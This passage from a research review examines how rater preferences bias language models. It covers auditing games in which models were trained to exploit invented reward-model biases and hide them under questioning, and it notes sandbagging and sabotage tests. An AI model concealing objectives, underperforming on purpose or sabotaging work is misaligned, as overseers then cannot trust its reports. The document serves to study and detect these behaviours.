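| After, if the model is warmer everywhere | 2.1 | 1.6 | 0.5 |
| After, if it is warmer only towards distressed users | 2.1 | 1.0 | 1.1 |

The interaction is the difference after training minus the difference before it, so it is 0 in the second row and 0.6 in the third. An evaluator who tested only distress prompts would see the same rise from 1.5 to 2.1 in both rows. An interaction is evidence against a uniform increase in warmth, which would fit almost any of the other explanations. The hypothesis about strain predicts an interaction because validation, mirroring and delayed advice should appeal to strained raters mainly when a prompt involves distress.

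But an ordinary preference for validation, equally strong for distressed users and neutral questions, can also produce an interaction, because a question about train times gives a model little to validate. Suppose the reference model opens with validation in 30% of its answers to distressed users and 1% of its answers to neutral questions. If raters prefer the validating version 53% of the time in both categories and beta is 0.1, the odds again rise by a factor of 3.3. The shares then rise to 59% and 3%, gains of 29 and 2 points.

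Comparing odds instead of percentages would remove this problem, since the odds rise by the same factor in both categories. The proposed test instead averages standardized measures, so it could mistake a uniform preference for one that depends on distress. A developer who asks raters to reward comfort before advice in a crisis would also create an interaction, on any scale. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk describe the uniform rise as a deliberately restricted benchmark and accept that deliberate design or differences in training data could explain an interaction.

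### Three checkpoints, and a judge that was not human

The checkpoints chosen for a pilot are the Tülu 3 8B models saved after supervised fine-tuning, DPO and the final reinforcement learning. They share a base model, so any difference between them must come from the later training. The supervised fine-tuned checkpoint is the baseline, and the final one shows whether any change made by DPO lasts through reinforcement learning, which adds no new preference judgments.

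The choice of Tülu 3 has a drawback for testing a hypothesis about human strain, because GPT-4o, not people, rated the answers newly generated for its DPO stage. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk use this to ask whether an AI judge can pass on an emotional style. If GPT-4o had learned to prefer immediate validation, its ratings could teach that preference to a model that no strained person had rated. A rise in immediate validation at the DPO stage would be consistent with this, but it would not show where GPT-4o's preference came from. Some of the fine-tuning examples also came from GPT-4o, so the baseline may already have part of the style.

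The 30 September 2026 version of their paper describes the pilot as a plan and reports no results. The pilot would check whether the measures are reliable, whether they rise and fall together as predicted, and whether they distinguish between prompt categories and training stages. The criteria include a correlation above 0.7 when the models answer the same prompts again, and an interaction larger than 0.3 standard deviations. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk state that even a positive result would not show that raters' stress caused the differences. A negative result would provide little evidence about models trained with other raters.

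Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk's most direct prediction is that a rater's preference for unconditional validation grows with cumulative exposure to distressing material. Testing this requires records of each rater's choices over time and of what that rater had seen, so only the developer or a contractor with those records could do it. Even those records might mislead if experienced raters receive different tasks from new ones. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk suggest controlled studies that compare ratings under neutral and stressful conditions. If researchers randomly assigned people to the conditions and gave everyone the same pairs of answers, a difference in choices between the groups would be evidence that stress had caused it. Such studies would need ethical review, because exposure to distressing material can harm participants.

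## Audits of models with planted biases

Nobody has a complete list of a commercial model's biases, not even the company that trained it. If an audit finds nothing, the model may be unbiased or the auditors may have missed something. When Wang and colleagues searched a real reward model for biases, they had to use another model to determine which candidates counted as biases. Researchers can avoid this problem by planting a bias in a model and asking auditors to find it without telling them what it is. They can then mark the auditors' answers right or wrong and compare how well auditors do with different kinds of access to the model.

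In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues at Anthropic trained a version of Claude Haiku to exploit a list of invented reward model biases and to hide that it was doing so, then had four teams investigate it blind. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues report in *AuditBench* (2026) that three of the four teams detected the hidden objective.

To give outsiders a similar model to practise on, Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, repeated the training with Llama 3.3 70B Instruct and published the model and its data. (A "model organism" is a model that researchers build with a known flaw in order to study it.)

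### Teaching a model 52 invented biases

The replication had three stages.

1. The researchers trained the model on synthetic documents about a fictional Oxford study that had found 52 biases in reward models. Reward models supposedly favour recipes that contain chocolate, for example, and penalize health advice that tells the user to see a doctor.
2. The model wrote six answers to each prompt, four of them under an instruction to maximize the reward model's score. A classifier counted how many of the invented biases each answer exploited. The researchers then used DPO to favour the two answers with the highest counts over the two with the lowest.
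3. One of the 52 biases was a strong dislike of answers admitting that RLHF might have distorted the model's behaviour. Another language model questioned the trained model about its goals, and a second round of DPO favoured replies that gave nothing away.

Marks and colleagues had used supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning in the second stage. Both teams held out five biases from this stage. The documents described all five, but the researchers removed every training pair that the classifier flagged as one where any of them could apply.

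In the replication, DPO made the five held-out biases more common, as well as the 46 it had rewarded. The model had therefore learned, roughly, to write whatever the documents claimed reward models like, rather than just 46 separate habits. This general tendency is the "hidden objective" that auditors have to find.

Unlike DPO, supervised fine-tuning on the high-scoring answers made the held-out biases rarer than they had been after training on the documents alone, though it did strengthen the rewarded ones. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues suspect that their filter missed some examples where a held-out bias could have applied but the answer didn't show it. Supervised fine-tuning would teach the model to imitate that omission, whereas an omission shared by both answers in a pair has no effect in DPO.

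### A film recommendation at the end of an answer

One of the invented biases is a preference for answers that recommend films. In a published example, a user asks for an answer about anything, such as photosynthesis. The model explains photosynthesis and ends by recommending documentaries about plants. It also shows another planted habit by giving the efficiency of photosynthesis as 3.5% and then as odds of 1:28.

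Most readers would not find the documentaries suspicious, because they are on topic and a helpful person might well have mentioned them. An evaluator who counted film recommendations across a few hundred unrelated prompts and compared the total with the original Llama's would probably see that something was wrong, but they would first have to think of counting films. The count also wouldn't show that the recommendations are related to the odds or to the chocolate in a soup recipe.

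Asking the model doesn't help much either. When the user in the example remarks that the recommendation seems tacked on, the model before concealment training attributes this to a bias in its reward model. The finished model replies that such suggestions are valuable to anyone who wants to learn more, an answer that an ordinary assistant could also give.

The planted biases are much easier to find with access to the training documents. A search for "movie" turns up texts claiming that reward models give higher scores to responses that recommend films, and those texts lead to the other planted biases.

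An auditor who has the weights can look for an internal signal that the habits share. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a model's internal activations into features that people can try to interpret. One of the 20 most active features responded when the model recommended films, wrote unnecessary decimals, cited a country's population or urged the user to vote. It also responded to the documents' descriptions of the biases. An auditor who noticed this feature would have reason to treat the habits as one problem. However, the researchers already knew what they were looking for, and in the original Llama the feature responds mainly to chemistry and technology. They say they are unsure whether it would have helped a blind team.

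Token probabilities can also be enough if the auditor has them for the model before and after training. *Diff Mining* (2026) describes a method for finding the tokens whose scores differ most between the two versions. On a model with the 52 biases, these tokens included "chocolate" and "Kotlin", a programming language that features in another of the biases. Several were variants of "AI", a clue to the theme the biases share.

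### Questioning the finished model

Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues also tried to expose the objective through queries alone. Before the concealment training, an automated questioner often got the model to mention reward model biases. After the training, the questioner almost never succeeded, even when the researchers told it what the objective was.

They then tried two less ordinary kinds of query. In user persona sampling, the auditor has the model write the user's next message instead of the assistant's. In one message generated before the concealment training, the simulated user asked why the assistant kept using unnecessary decimal places. In third person sampling, the auditor gives the model a text about an assistant that behaves strangely, ending with "The root cause of these behaviors is that", and the model continues it. Marks and colleagues had obtained information about the biases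 in 1.2% of samples with user persona sampling and 11.4% with third person sampling. In the replication, both rates were close to zero.

The replication took 100 samples with each method. If user persona sampling still worked 1.2% of the time, 100 samples would contain no successes about 30% of the time, so its failure here may be due to chance. Third person sampling would almost certainly have succeeded at least once if it still worked 11.4% of the time. The Llama model was therefore harder to expose with this method than the original, perhaps because its concealment training differed.

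All these tests counted only text that mentioned reward models or their biases. The finished model still exploited the biases as often as it had before the concealment training. An evaluator with text outputs could therefore still have detected the film recommendations, but could no longer have learned the reason for them by querying the model. The same problem arises with raters, since an evaluator can detect a bias in a model's outputs without being able to attribute it to them.

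Taylor and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, ran a blind game about a different kind of flaw, in which auditors looked for models that deliberately underperform on tests. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues report that black-box query access was also not enough to identify these models.

### Agents that repeat the audit

A human team can play a given auditing game only once, because afterwards it knows the answer. Teams also differ in skill, so results from four teams can't show how much a particular tool helps. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025) replaces the teams with an AI agent that researchers can restart as many times as they like.

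The agent could chat with the model from the original game, search its training data and use interpretability tools. It found the hidden objective in 13% of runs. It often settled on an early hypothesis and stopped considering others. The success rate rose to 42% when the researchers ran many agents in parallel and pooled their findings. These figures may overstate the agent's ability, because Anthropic developed and tested it on the same game.

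Searching the training data and using interpretability tools were key to the audits' success. In one run, an interpretability tool led the agent to suspect that the model recommended bottled water too often, and the agent could then confirm this just by asking the model questions in chat.

Later agents could audit a model without its training data. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train one copy of a model to describe an internal activation in words and another to rebuild the activation from the description. The better the reconstruction, the more information the description must contain. Agents that read these descriptions found the root cause of the planted behaviour more often than agents without them. The method still requires the model's weights. The descriptions also sometimes contain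 false details, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues look for themes that recur across them.

### AuditBench: 14 behaviours in 56 models

Showing which tools work in general requires more than one planted objective. AuditBench covers 14 hidden behaviours, including flattery, deference to mistaken users, opposition to AI regulation and a subtle preference for Russia's interests. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues trained four versions of Llama 3.3 70B Instruct for each behaviour, 56 models in total.

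Half of the models learned their behaviour from 40,000 documents describing it, and the other half from 3,000 conversations demonstrating it, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones. The researchers then trained every model not to reveal the behaviour when questioned. They used supervised fine-tuning on discreet replies for half of the models and KTO, a relative of DPO, for the rest. KTO also penalized revealing replies, and it concealed the behaviours better.

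The auditor, an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5, investigated each model until it had written 25,000 tokens and then submitted ten guesses. A run counted as a success if a classifier judged that any of the ten described the planted behaviour. Each tool had 896 runs, 16 per model. The table gives the success rates for ordinary chat and for several tools added to it.

| Tool added to ordinary chat | Access needed | Success rate |
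|---|---|---|
| None | Messages and system prompts | 35.5% |
| Summaries of 50 automated test conversations | Messages and system prompts | 30.9% |
| Prefilling, user persona sampling or raw text completion, one query at a time | Control over the text format | 34.5–35.0% |
| Prefilling in batches | Control over the text format | 51.6% |
| User persona sampling in batches | Control over the text format | 53.2% |
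| Raw text completion in batches | Control over the text format | 58.0% |
| Steering the activations towards honesty | Weights | 22.3% |

In prefilling, the auditor writes the first words of the model's reply and the model continues it. In raw text completion, the model continues a text that isn't formatted as a chat. For the batches, a second language model wrote 20 or 100 varied inputs at once, and the agent received all the results together.

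The three batch tools did best, ahead of every tool that used the model's weights. Their advantage came from running in batches, because agents used the tools badly when they had to write each input themselves. In two thirds of the runs that offered raw text completion, the agent never tried it. With prefilling, the agent often supplied an opening that the model would probably have written anyway.

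The agent reliably found flattery, self-promotion and attempts to bond with the user through chat alone, because these appear in ordinary answers. It rarely discovered by chatting that some models gave only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers, because those models treated everyone else normally. When the batch tool had these models write users' messages, many of the invented users claimed to work at Anthropic. The agent then compared how the model treated people from different companies. It found the behaviour in 15 of 16 runs for one of the two versions with weaker concealment training, and in 14 of 16 for the other.

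Deference to mistaken users is much easier to detect when the evaluator already suspects it, and a few hundred paired prompts can then be enough. The agent started without that suspicion and identified the behaviour in only 17 of 64 runs through chat, but in 41 when it had the summaries of automated conversations. The same summaries made it worse at identifying a planted concern for animal welfare, which it found in 37 runs instead of 60, because it relied on them and explored less on its own.

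The agent could also misinterpret the evidence. One planted behaviour made a model steadily more enthusiastic as a conversation went on. The summaries described this directly, but the agent mistook it for sycophancy.

### What an outsider could have used

"Black-box" has no fixed meaning in this research. *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* applies it to a method that amplifies differences in token scores, which many commercial services don't reveal. AuditBench uses it for raw text completion and user persona sampling, which require the auditor to omit or rearrange the markers that separate the user's turns from the assistant's. A typical chat service adds these markers itself. Some services have allowed prefilling, but an evaluator can't count on it.

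For someone who can only send messages, the relevant figure is therefore 35.5% rather than 58%. That may be too low, because the benchmark had no tool for sending large batches of varied but ordinary prompts. The automated conversations came closest, but their instructions focused on high-stakes sabotage, which has little to do with most of the 14 behaviours. Haiku 4.5 is also a small model by current standards, and Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues expect that more capable agents may need less help from their tools.

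The benchmark allows ten guesses, which is generous. An agent that names one planted behaviour and nine imaginary ones succeeds, but a developer would have to check all ten. A guess scored as wrong may also describe a real bias in Llama that nobody planted.

A smaller auditing game also tested for false alarms. In January 2026, Anthropic gave a human auditor and an automated agent five models, three of which it had trained to sabotage work inside the company. They identified all three and flagged neither of the two harmless ones. Flipping a coin for each model would give that result about 3% of the time. This was an easy case, though, because Anthropic had not trained the three models to avoid detection.

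### From planted biases to raters' biases

Marks and colleagues' result comes from four teams auditing one model. With three successes out of four, the underlying success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 20% to 99%. AuditBench largely solves this problem by using many models and repeated runs, but it replaces human auditors with an agent that sometimes fails in ways a person wouldn't.

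The use of documents to teach the planted biases remains a partly unsolved problem, because nobody writes documents describing raters' unconscious tastes for a model to learn from. An auditor may get a model to repeat what the documents said about its bias, but a model that learned a habit from comparisons alone may have no such sentences to repeat.

The AuditBench results suggest that detection depends heavily on how the behaviour was trained in. Runs using batches of raw text completions found the planted behaviour about 85% of the time in models trained on documents. The overall rate was 58%, which implies a rate of about 31% for models trained on conversations. For conversation-trained models with the stronger concealment training, nine of the twelve added tools did worse than chat alone, and none improved on it by more than 2.1 percentage points. Query-only methods have therefore improved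 mostly on document-trained models, which least resemble a model shaped by raters.

The planted biases are probably harder to find than rater-induced ones because the models were trained to hide them. Developers don't normally train a model to hide a tendency to write lists or long answers. If a rater-induced bias appears in most answers, as flattery does, the benchmark results suggest that chatting with the model can be enough to find it.

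Stronger behaviours are also easier to detect. The conversation-trained models learned from 3,000 demonstrations of one behaviour, and Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues warn that such narrow training may leave clearer traces than a tendency that emerges gradually. An auditor would have less to notice in a model trained on the choices of raters who preferred one kind of answer 53% of the time, among many unrelated comparisons.

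None of these games required auditors to determine whether raters caused the bias. In the replication, comparisons taught the model to exploit the biases, but a classifier made the choices. In AuditBench, the behaviours came from documents and example conversations. A closer test would train an assistant on human comparisons with a planted bias, like the bold-text bias Zhang and colleagues planted in a reward model's training data. Blind auditors would have to find the bias and say whether it came from the raters, the example answers or the developer's instructions. The game would need control models in which the same bias came from the examples or the instructions, because otherwise an auditor who always blamed the raters would always be right.

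Some recent evidence comes from biases that nobody planted. In *Would This Change Your Answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) had an AI agent look for unexpected behaviour in a model's ordinary answers. The agent then edited the prompt in 5 to 15 ways, collected new answers and measured whether the behaviour became more or less common. In one case, a model made a coding error, apparently because the parameter names were misleading. If so, renaming them should prevent the error.

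The researchers used the measured results to test three tools that read a model's activations, each of which had helped in earlier audits of planted behaviours. Another agent had to predict whether an edit would change the behaviour. It did no better with any of the tools than an agent that had only read the conversation. The tools' output usually described both the behaviour and the relevant part of the prompt, but hardly ever described one as causing the other. Karvonen and colleagues note that most of the behaviours were simple, and that the tools may be more useful for complex ones.

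The edits need only query access, so an outside evaluator could run the same experiments on a closed model. The experiments can show that a model recommends documentaries when the user sounds curious and stops when the user sounds busy, but not how it learned to do so.

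## What annotation records show, and what they miss

Annotation records let an auditor look for raters' preferences directly instead of inferring them from a finished model. But nobody can read hundreds of thousands of comparisons, and an auditor has to think of a feature before counting it. Sharma and colleagues scored the answers in Anthropic's data on 23 features chosen in advance, so they would have missed a preference for anything else. *What's in My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that derives the features from the comparisons.

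### From pairs of answers to a list of preferences

The method works on the differences between answers.

1. An embedding model turns each answer into a list of 1,536 numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists.
2. The researchers subtract one answer's list from the other's, which leaves a numerical description of how the two differ.
3. A sparse autoencoder learns to rebuild these differences from 32 features, using only about four for any one pair. A positive value means that answer A has more of the feature, and a negative value means that B has.
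4. GPT-5 reads five pairs with high values and describes in words what sets the two answers apart. A smaller model then applies the description to 300 other pairs. The researchers keep the feature only if those judgments correlate significantly with its values.
5. A logistic regression estimates how each remaining feature is related to the raters' choices.

The regression has the form

P(raters choose A over B) = σ(a + bz + gℓ)

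where z is the feature's value, b is the effect of interest and ℓ, the difference in word count, adjusts for length. For easier reading, Movva and colleagues convert b into a change in win rate, the share of comparisons that an answer wins.

They applied the method to seven datasets, after removing questions with objectively correct answers, because embeddings are unlikely to capture whether an answer is right. On average, about 20 of the 32 features passed the test in step 4. To check that the features matter, the researchers used them to predict raters' choices and measured the AUC, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect ranking. The features reached 0.672 on average, and a reward model trained on the same comparisons reached 0.766. The features captured 93% of the reward model's lead over guessing on LMArena's votes, but only 30% on hh-rlhf, Anthropic's collection.

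Some raters in one dataset also explained their choices in writing, but the method did not use those explanations. In 60.4% of cases, the explanation matched at least one of the pair's four active features, compared with 33.3% for four random inactive features.

The list of features is still incomplete. Allowing 128 features instead of 32 on one dataset produced 72 distinct ones instead of 24. The standard version also embeds only the answers, so it is poorly suited to detecting sycophancy, which depends on what the user said. Adding the prompt made little difference on most datasets, but on hh-rlhf, terms for the interaction between prompt and answer raised the AUC of predictions made with the full embeddings from 0.647 to 0.674.

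### Preferences that a dataset cannot record

The first four steps show how the compared answers differ, and therefore which preferences the dataset can measure. They don't use the raters' choices. If both answers in every pair are equally formal, the raters' choices contain no information about their preference for formality, however strong it is.

PRISM and a newer collection, Community Alignment, gave participants the same instruction to start conversations about values. PRISM took its answers from many models, and they differ mainly in style, tone and whether the model engages with the question at all. Community Alignment had one model write four answers that reflected "diverse values". Those answers are similar in style but differ in content, such as whether they mention the environment or recommend practical steps. The two collections would therefore record different preferences even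 if the same people had rated both.

Bhatia and colleagues' finding about answers with much the same political stance showed that an auditor can use this to rule out an explanation. A developer can run the same check before paying anyone to rate answers.

### Votes against refusals, and against sustainability

The table shows some of the preferences that Movva and colleagues found, after adjustment for length.

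| Dataset | Feature of the answer | Change in win rate |
|---|---|---|
| LMArena | Refuses the user's request | −31% |
| LMArena | Uses headings, lists and bold text | +19% |
| hh-rlhf | Complies with a violent or illegal request instead of refusing | −14% |
| hh-rlhf | Expresses uncertainty or deflects the question | −14% |
| PRISM | Declines to give a personal opinion on a controversial topic | −14% |
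| PRISM | Asserts definite opinions instead of staying neutral | −8% |
| Reddit | Offers anecdotes or encouragement instead of practical guidance | +10% |
| Community Alignment | Emphasizes sustainability | −34% |

(The Reddit data consist of comments written by people, with upvotes in place of ratings.)

LMArena's voters and Anthropic's raters had opposite preferences about refusing harmful requests. In the LMArena pairs with the highest values for the refusal feature, one answer typically correctly refused a toxic request while the other complied, and voters overwhelmingly chose the answer that complied. Many developers mix the two datasets and so train on conflicting preferences.

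The sustainability result shows how easy it is to misread a preference even with the annotation records. The examples suggest that raters rejected answers mentioning sustainability because those answers missed the point, rather than out of hostility to environmental concerns, and 75% of the raters described themselves as politically centrist or left-leaning. For example, when a user asks for outfit ideas for a formal event, and one answer suggests a tuxedo while the other explains that sustainability should come first, it is reasonable to choose the tuxedo. But a reward model trained on many such choices could learn to penalize any mention of sustainability, including in answers about energy policy. The raters' choices would then have given the model a bias that most of the raters did not hold.

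### Reversing a thousand votes

To show that annotators' choices changed a model, someone has to change the choices and retrain, because a correlation in the records isn't enough. That experiment was missing for Claude 2's sycophancy, but Movva and colleagues ran one on a small reward model. They took the LMArena comparisons with the highest values for the refusal feature, swapped the winner and loser in up to 1,000 of them, and retrained the model.

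The reward model trained on the original votes scored 8.9% on the safety questions of RewardBench 2, where guessing would give 25%. When trained with 1,000 of those votes reversed, it scored 46.2%. Its accuracy on other subjects, such as mathematics and following instructions, did not change significantly. Since only the labels differed, the votes must have caused much of the difference.

However, reversing the votes also trained the second reward model on 1,000 comparisons that favoured refusals, so part of the 37-point gain came from new safety training rather than from removing the original votes. Deleting those comparisons would have given a cleaner estimate of how much harm the votes did. The experiment also tested only the reward model, and the effect on an assistant trained with it might have been smaller or larger.

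The same votes affect LMArena's rankings. When the 1,000 votes were reversed, Claude 3.5 Sonnet gained 112 points and overtook Gemini 1.5 Pro, and 16 of 30 models moved by at least 50 points. A model's low rank may therefore partly reflect its refusals.

### Traits in the data and traits in released models

Inverse Constitutional AI, an earlier method, also works without a prepared list. A language model reads individual comparisons and proposes principles that would explain them, such as "choose the more direct answer". The method then groups similar principles, tests how well each predicts the choices and keeps the best. In Movva and colleagues' comparison, 28 of its top 50 principles across five datasets were significant predictors, compared with 43 of the top 50 features from their method. It also missed the LMArena votes for unsafe answers. Its principles tended to be broader, and some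 added information that the other method lacked, so an auditor could reasonably run both.

The researchers behind Inverse Constitutional AI built on it in a toolkit that can also examine finished models. Findeis, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Feedback Forensics*, have an AI judge decide which answer in a pair shows more of a trait, such as verbosity. They then compare its decisions with the raters' choices:

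strength = (2 × agreement − 1) × share of pairs in which the trait differs

If the answers differ in verbosity in 80% of pairs, and raters choose the more verbose one in 60% of those, the strength is 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16. To measure a model's traits, the toolkit uses the answer the model wrote in place of the answer raters chose. The table shows both uses. The model columns compare each model with GPT-4o on 500 prompts from LMArena users. MultiPref is a public dataset with several raters per comparison.

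| Trait | LMArena voters | MultiPref, non-expert raters | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| More verbose | 0.16 | 0.37 | 0.70 | 0.07 | −0.21 |
| More structured formatting | 0.17 | 0.25 to 0.26 | 0.67 | 0.07 | −0.12 |
| More concise | −0.09 | −0.32 to −0.31 | −0.42 | −0.07 | 0.34 |

Gemini 2.5 Pro's answers differ from GPT-4o's in the direction that both groups of raters favoured, and GPT-5's differ in the opposite direction. Findeis and colleagues measured datasets and models separately and did not test whether one had influenced the other, so these differences don't show that Google's raters liked long answers and OpenAI's liked short ones. GPT-4o was also trained on preferences, so GPT-5 may write more than people want and still be more concise than GPT-4o.

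Preferences also varied by task. LMArena voters favoured verbosity in songwriting (0.20) but slightly disfavoured it in professional emails (−0.03). An auditor who compares a model's emails with the average preference across all votes could wrongly find a mismatch.

In MultiPref, expert raters favoured verbosity slightly less (0.30) than non-experts (0.32), and GPT-4 Turbo, judging the same answers, favoured it slightly more than either group (0.38). The order was the same for formatting. These preferences were similar enough that a model could have learned verbosity from either the human raters or the AI judge.

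The toolkit also works on models that are no longer available, as long as someone kept their answers. In April 2025, Meta released Llama 4 Maverick while an experimental version competed on LMArena. LMArena later published the experimental version's answers, and Findeis and colleagues had the public model answer the same prompts. The experimental version was more verbose (0.97) and more enthusiastic (0.95) in nearly every pair. Voters reward length, but we can't tell from the comparison how Meta produced the difference.

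### What rater identities add

Annotation records that don't identify raters show only the average preference, which may be shared by almost everyone or hide a split. Community Alignment records which rater made each choice, so Movva and colleagues could estimate a separate effect for each rater. On average, raters disliked prose where a list was possible, with an effect of −0.37, but the standard deviation between raters was 0.42, by far the largest of any feature. About 18% of raters preferred prose.

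Researchers can also test explanations for a bias by linking raters' identities to their survey answers. Raters' dislike of sustainability varied significantly with their politics and country, so irrelevance was probably not the only reason for it. The preference for lists varied with age, education and gender.

A different approach asks which individual choices did the damage. Min, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions*, estimate how a reward model's errors on a small test set would change if one training comparison counted slightly more. For comparison i,

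influence = −(gradient of the test loss)ᵀ × H⁻¹ × (gradient of the loss on i)

Here the gradients measure how each loss changes with the model's parameters, and H is the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss, which accounts for how the rest of the data constrains the parameters. A positive value means the comparison makes the test errors worse. The choice of test set determines which bias the method detects. To find length bias, the researchers used comparisons in which the better answer was also concise.

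Researchers took 15,000 comparisons from hh-rlhf and reversed 6.56% of the labels to favour longer answers. In a separate experiment, they reversed 4.17% to favour sycophantic answers. A reversed comparison received a higher influence score than an untouched one 80% of the time for length and 71% for sycophancy. They then applied the length test to the original data. People who inspected the 100 comparisons scored as most harmful judged 47 to be mislabelled, compared with 13 in a random sample of 100.

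The method needs a bias to look for and a trustworthy test set. The test set can have as few as 50 comparisons, but they should resemble the training data. The 80% fell to 62% when the test set came from another collection. The people who inspected the 100 comparisons also did not establish that a preference for length had caused the 47 errors. Min and colleagues did not use rater identities, so they could identify comparisons but not the raters behind them. A developer who has rater identities could add up each rater's scores to see whether a few raters or nearly all of them made the harmful choices.

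### Inconsistent raters

With rater identities, researchers can also check whether each rater is consistent. In PRISM, one participant rated the same reply to "Hello" 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. *Position* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) argues that many such ratings reflect no preference, because people asked for a judgment will give one even when they have no opinion.

Their main evidence on consequences comes from PluriHarms, in which people rated how harmful prompts were from 0 to 100. The researchers compared each person's ratings of similar prompts. When two prompts meant the same thing in different words, the ratings differed by more than 30 points in 16.7% of cases. One rater gave 100 to one request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to another.

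Such errors seem to skew the ratings rather than cancel out, as random errors mostly would. The more consistent half of the raters gave harm ratings 13.2 points higher on average than the less consistent half. Removing highly inconsistent raters reversed the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts.

Removing the same number of raters at random would also flip some verdicts, so part of that figure is due to chance. The link between consistency and strictness may be partly an artifact of the rating scale, since someone who rates nearly every prompt close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent. The raters judged how harmful prompts were, and people may be more consistent when they compare two answers side by side. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering raters would improve a reward model. Demographic and psychological traits explained almost none of the inconsistency,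 so a developer could not have used them to screen out these raters.

Consistency is a poor test for bias in any case. A rater who always chooses the longer answer passes it perfectly.

### A bias that every rater shares

Like agreement rates, these checks can't detect a bias that all raters hold equally. More comparisons don't help either, for a mathematical reason.

Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi (2026), in *BA-DPO*, extend the Bradley–Terry model so that each rater can have a bias towards some feature, such as a closing offer of help. Let r be an answer's quality, let δ be 1 if the answer has the feature and 0 otherwise, and let θₖ be rater k's bias. Then

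P(rater k chooses A over B) = σ(r(A) − r(B) + θₖ(δ(A) − δ(B)))

Now add any number c to the quality of every answer with the feature, and subtract c from every rater's bias. The expression inside σ becomes

[r(A) + cδ(A)] − [r(B) + cδ(B)] + (θₖ − c)(δ(A) − δ(B))

= r(A) − r(B) + θₖ(δ(A) − δ(B))

Adding the same constant, c, to every rater's bias leaves the probability of every choice unchanged, because c cancels. The comparisons can therefore show how much more biased one rater is than another, provided that the raters are linked by comparisons they judged in common, but they can't show the raters' average bias.

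Suppose two answers differ only in that one includes an offer of help, and that Ann chooses that answer 60% of the time and Ben 50%. Their log-odds of choosing it are 0.41 and 0. The offer may add nothing, in which case Ben is neutral and Ann overvalues it. It may also improve the answer by 0.41, in which case Ann judges it correctly and Ben undervalues it. A million more choices would let us estimate the gap of 0.41 between them precisely, but would not show which explanation is right.

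If every rater chooses the offer 53% of the time, the records will clearly show the preference but not whether it is a bias. Deciding that requires a standard from outside the comparisons, such as a written instruction from the developer that offers of help should not count, or an answer key for factual questions. Ferrara and colleagues suggest using a small set of judgments from people known to be unbiased, though confirming that they are unbiased would need other evidence.

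### Removing a shared bias by assumption

DPO has no term for a rater's bias, so it treats the whole preference as quality. BA-DPO adds the θ terms to the training and requires a value for c. By default, training starts from the reference model with every bias at zero. In practice, the biases then absorb most of the shared preference, and the trained model keeps roughly the reference model's rate of the feature. The developer can also set a target rate. Ferrara and colleagues call the choice of c normative, because the raters' choices can't determine it.

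They tested BA-DPO on answers signed with first names, using 60 simulated raters who favoured certain names. A name doesn't affect an answer's quality, so the right value for c was known. Ordinary DPO raised a small model's probability of signing with a woman's name from 50% to 96%. With BA-DPO, the probability was 55% using a single bias shared by all raters and 54% using a separate bias for each rater. Across two models and two kinds of name, BA-DPO removed 81% to 95% of the shift.

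Rater identities therefore made almost no difference to the trained model, because it has no information about who is rating and can learn only what the raters have in common. Identities did help find the biased raters. The estimated biases correlated with the planted ones at 0.95 or more, and an offset shared by all raters does not affect a correlation.

With real raters, the right answer is unknown. On MultiPref, DPO lengthened the small model's average answer from 289 to 385 tokens, and BA-DPO removed about half of the increase. Some of the extra length may have been useful, but the 227 raters' choices don't show how much.

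The MultiPref experiments also show that the size of a preference in the records is a poor predictor of its size in the outputs. Much longer answers and answers with Markdown formatting each won roughly 73% of the relevant comparisons. However, DPO made the answers a third longer but raised the share with Markdown only from 58% to 62%, which is within the margin of error. An auditor who predicted two similar biases from the records would probably have found just one by examining only the outputs.

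### Number sequences that carry a favourite animal

So far, the feature that spread to the model was at least visible in the compared answers. *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels* describes a case where it was not. The researchers asked Qwen 2.5 7B to continue short lists of numbers and collected five continuations of each. A second copy of the same model served as the judge. The researchers gave the judge a system prompt saying that it loved cats, for example, and measured how probable it found each continuation. They then repeated this with a neutral system prompt. The judge's score was the difference:

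score = ln(probability with the cat prompt) − ln(probability with the neutral prompt)

The highest-scoring continuation became the chosen answer, and the lowest-scoring one became the rejected answer. The researchers trained the first copy by DPO on up to 30,000 such pairs, then asked it to name its favourite animal from a list of five.

The comparisons contained only numbers and never mentioned animals, but training on them raised the model's preference for cats by 5.5 points relative to a control model. Training with every choice reversed lowered it by 7.9 points. With lions as the target, the original choices raised the preference by 9.5 points. The effect was weakest for pandas. In some cases, a second round of writing, judging and training strengthened the effect.

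The formula for ideal preference training suggests why this can work. If the reward equals the judge's score, beta is 1 and the reference model is the neutral model, then

trained probability = neutral probability × (cat-prompt probability / neutral probability) = cat-prompt probability

In this ideal case, training makes the model write numbers exactly as it would if told to love cats. The same weights produce its answers about animals, so those can change too. The real experiment kept only the highest and lowest scores, so the formula explains the direction of the change better than its size.

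This explanation also shows why the result may not apply to people. The judge and the student were copies of one model, and the researchers computed the "choices" from tiny differences in that model's probabilities. A human rater who loves cats has no access to those probabilities and no known reason to prefer the same numbers. The researchers ran only preliminary tests on judges that choose by writing an answer, as most AI judges do. The closest experiment with human choices, the four-country study of PRISM raters, found no clear trace of the raters' opinions, but it was too small to rule out a modest effect.

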